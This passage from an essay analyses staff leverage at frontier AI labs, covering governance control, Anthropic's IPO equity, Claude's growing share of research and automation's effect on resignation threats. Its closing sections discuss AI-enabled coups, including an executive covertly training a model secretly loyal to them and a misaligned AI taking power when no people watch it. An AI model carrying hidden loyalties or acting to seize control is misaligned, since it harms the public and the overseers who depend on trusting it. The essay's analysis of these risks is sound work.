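| Lab | Who has control |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The co-founders' company can elect three of seven directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four |
| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the directors of the business |
| Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half of the votes at Alphabet |
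| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes |
| xAI | Elon Musk has a majority of the votes at SpaceX |

Employees can't elect a director by themselves at any of the five labs. At Anthropic, even the largest investors have little formal say. Amazon owns 14.6% and Google 13.4%, but their shares carry no vote on general matters, according to Zinner. The same is true of the shares that Nvidia, Microsoft and five other companies, including Google, bought alongside the listing.

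Suppliers have rights under their contracts. AMD, for example, agreed to provide some of its financing only as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. Zinner cautions that having such rights does not show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. There is also no public evidence that a supplier has used them in a dispute with staff.

Founder control can work for staff or against them. A founder who shares their objections can turn down a profitable contract without fear that shareholders will replace the board, but one who disagrees can ignore staff and shareholders alike. Alex Turner's campaign at Google concentrated on Jeff Dean, who had great influence over the research but did not control the shareholder votes.

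### Shares that free some staff and tie others

Anthropic began trading on 19 November, after selling shares at $83 each. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) multiplied that price by the number of shares tied to employees' options and stock units, which gives an average of $43.9 million for each of 5,300 employees. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, calls it a windfall. A typical employee could spend far less than the average, because the total does not subtract what staff must pay to exercise their options, such totals normally include unvested awards, and early employees hold much more than recent ones. Staff could also sell only 10% of their shares on the first day, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*.

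Suppose one employee joined years ago and has $20 million in vested shares and $2 million unvested. Another joined in February 2026 with a $4 million grant, when Anthropic's valuation was $380 billion. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, that grant would be worth about $16 million before dilution. After nine months on a four-year schedule, $3 million of that would be vested and $13 million unvested. The first employee can easily afford to resign over a contract, while the second, though rich by most standards, would give up more than four times what they would keep.

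The rise in Anthropic's value has therefore made the first employee's threat to leave more believable and the second's less believable. Most of the company's staff are probably more like the second employee, because they joined recently.

A high valuation also gives people a reason to keep quiet even after all their shares have vested. If a public warning cut the share price by 5%, the employees' pool would lose about $11.6 billion, or $2.2 million per person on average. Colleagues might resent the critic for that, but they would struggle to prove the critic was to blame, because ordinary trading moves the price by more than 5%. The price reached $114.99 on the first day of trading, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and closed at $88.91 the next day.

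OpenAI's employees will have to rely on tender offers to sell their shares until at least 2027.

Wealth also lets staff influence policy without resigning. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. People who plan to give their shares away may still want the share price to be high, because that means more money for their cause.

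Staff could become major political donors. One thousandth of Anthropic's employee pool would be about $230 million, three times what Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz gave Leading the Future. So far, no public evidence links a staff donation to a change in a lab's policy.

### How much of the research does Claude do?

Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to an October securities filing reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The company had put the figure at 80% in June (The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*). Its engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it.

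In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models. People supervised the work that Claude led.

Models that rate their own contribution may overstate it. Epoch AI, a research group, found in November that models preferred their own output to better human work. But this bias could explain such a steep rise only if it grew between February and August.

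Anthropic has also tested Claude's research judgement by comparing the model's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

Research has sped up much less than these figures might suggest. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Claude was already writing a large majority of the code, so something else must have been slowing the work down. The most likely constraints are human judgement and computing power. Researchers keep their leverage if judgement is scarce, but the lab's suppliers gain it if chips are.

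### What automation does to a threat to resign

Automation can reduce the cost of replacing someone. A newcomer can ask an AI system how the code works, and the system can continue a departed researcher's experiments. In the earlier example, 20 researchers each had a one in five chance of leaving, and the lab's expected loss was $200 million. If the cost of replacing each person falls from $50 million to $10 million, the expected loss falls to $40 million.

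The lab would then refuse to reword the contract, because rewording it would cost $50 million. It would agree only if the group had at least 26 researchers, or if each of the 20 were more than 25% likely to leave.

Refusing to work on a single project would also become less effective. In the earlier example of a project that needed five of 40 qualified engineers, the 36th refusal left the lab with too few. If AI lets one engineer do the whole job, all 40 would have to refuse.

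No lab has published its replacement costs, so the fall to $10 million is only an illustration. The cost of replacing the best-known researchers may not have fallen at all. Google was still offering large retention bonuses in the summer of 2026.

The expectation of automation can affect how researchers bargain before automation changes a lab's costs. According to Axios, some researchers think they have less and less time left in which their expertise commands a premium. They might protest while a threat to leave still works, or keep quiet and earn as much as they can. They also have reason to doubt any promise they win now, because a lab that accepts a limit to keep its researchers may drop it once it needs fewer of them. A legally binding agreement would protect them better than a published principle, which the company can delete, as Google did in 2025.

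### The people who direct and check the work

Automation could instead make some people more valuable. When AI does most of the routine work, mistakes in choosing the task or checking the result affect much more output. Suppose a lab came to depend on four people, and losing any one of them would cost it $250 million. If each had a one in five chance of leaving, the expected loss would again be $200 million. Most of the other 16 researchers' leverage would have shifted to those four.

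Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming tool, between October 2025 and April 2026. Users typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. But people in every major occupation could succeed at coding tasks, which suggests that the ability to write code is becoming less scarce.

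For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models a range of tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

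These weaknesses are in the skills that senior researchers are paid for, so the results support the view that some people remain hard to replace. But Epoch does not train frontier models, and the leading labs have stronger models than those they have released. Claude's share of Anthropic's research also grew quickly in 2026, so the results may soon be out of date.

Even if a few people gain leverage, they may not use it for their colleagues. They are likely to be senior and wealthy, and some will be executives. Four people can agree on a demand more easily than 20, but the lab can also pay them off more easily. If the lab paid each of them the $15 million that Turner feared Google would offer, keeping all four would cost $60 million, less than a third of the expected loss.

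### When leaders no longer need staff

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove a check on people who try to seize power. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse to help. A leader whose AI systems could do those jobs would not need their consent. The paper considers future systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber offence, and it counts the leaders of frontier AI projects among the people most likely to stage a coup.

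A similar problem could arise inside a lab. Suppose a chief executive wanted a model that was secretly loyal to them. Today they would need help from many engineers, any of whom could refuse or tell someone. If AI systems did most of the training and testing, the executive might need only two or three accomplices. Other employees might never see the work, so they would lose the ability to obstruct or expose the plan.

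One reply is that staff have been an unreliable check. In 2023, OpenAI's employees helped to remove the directors most willing to overrule Altman, and Google signed its Pentagon contract despite its employees' objections. These cases show that staff often fail to stop policies that many people consider acceptable. They are weaker evidence of how staff would respond to a coup, which far more employees would refuse to support.

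AI systems might also refuse orders to seize power illegally if a lab trained them to, and Davidson and colleagues recommend rules of this kind. But the people who control the training could remove the refusal, so outsiders would have to be able to test the models the lab uses internally.

A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* at LessWrong, an online forum, argues that leaders plotting a coup who couldn't rely on people to watch their AI systems would have to trust the systems themselves, which would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take power. That risk might deter a cautious leader, but it would make a reckless one more dangerous.

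Leaders would still need chips, electricity and money. The suppliers and investors that make it hard for dissenters to start a rival lab could refuse to support an executive who was plainly breaking the law. But they would have to know about it first, and at present they would probably learn of it from an employee. The outside evaluators who began work at Anthropic this autumn could partly fill that role if they can see the internal models and the company can't end their access for reporting something it dislikes.
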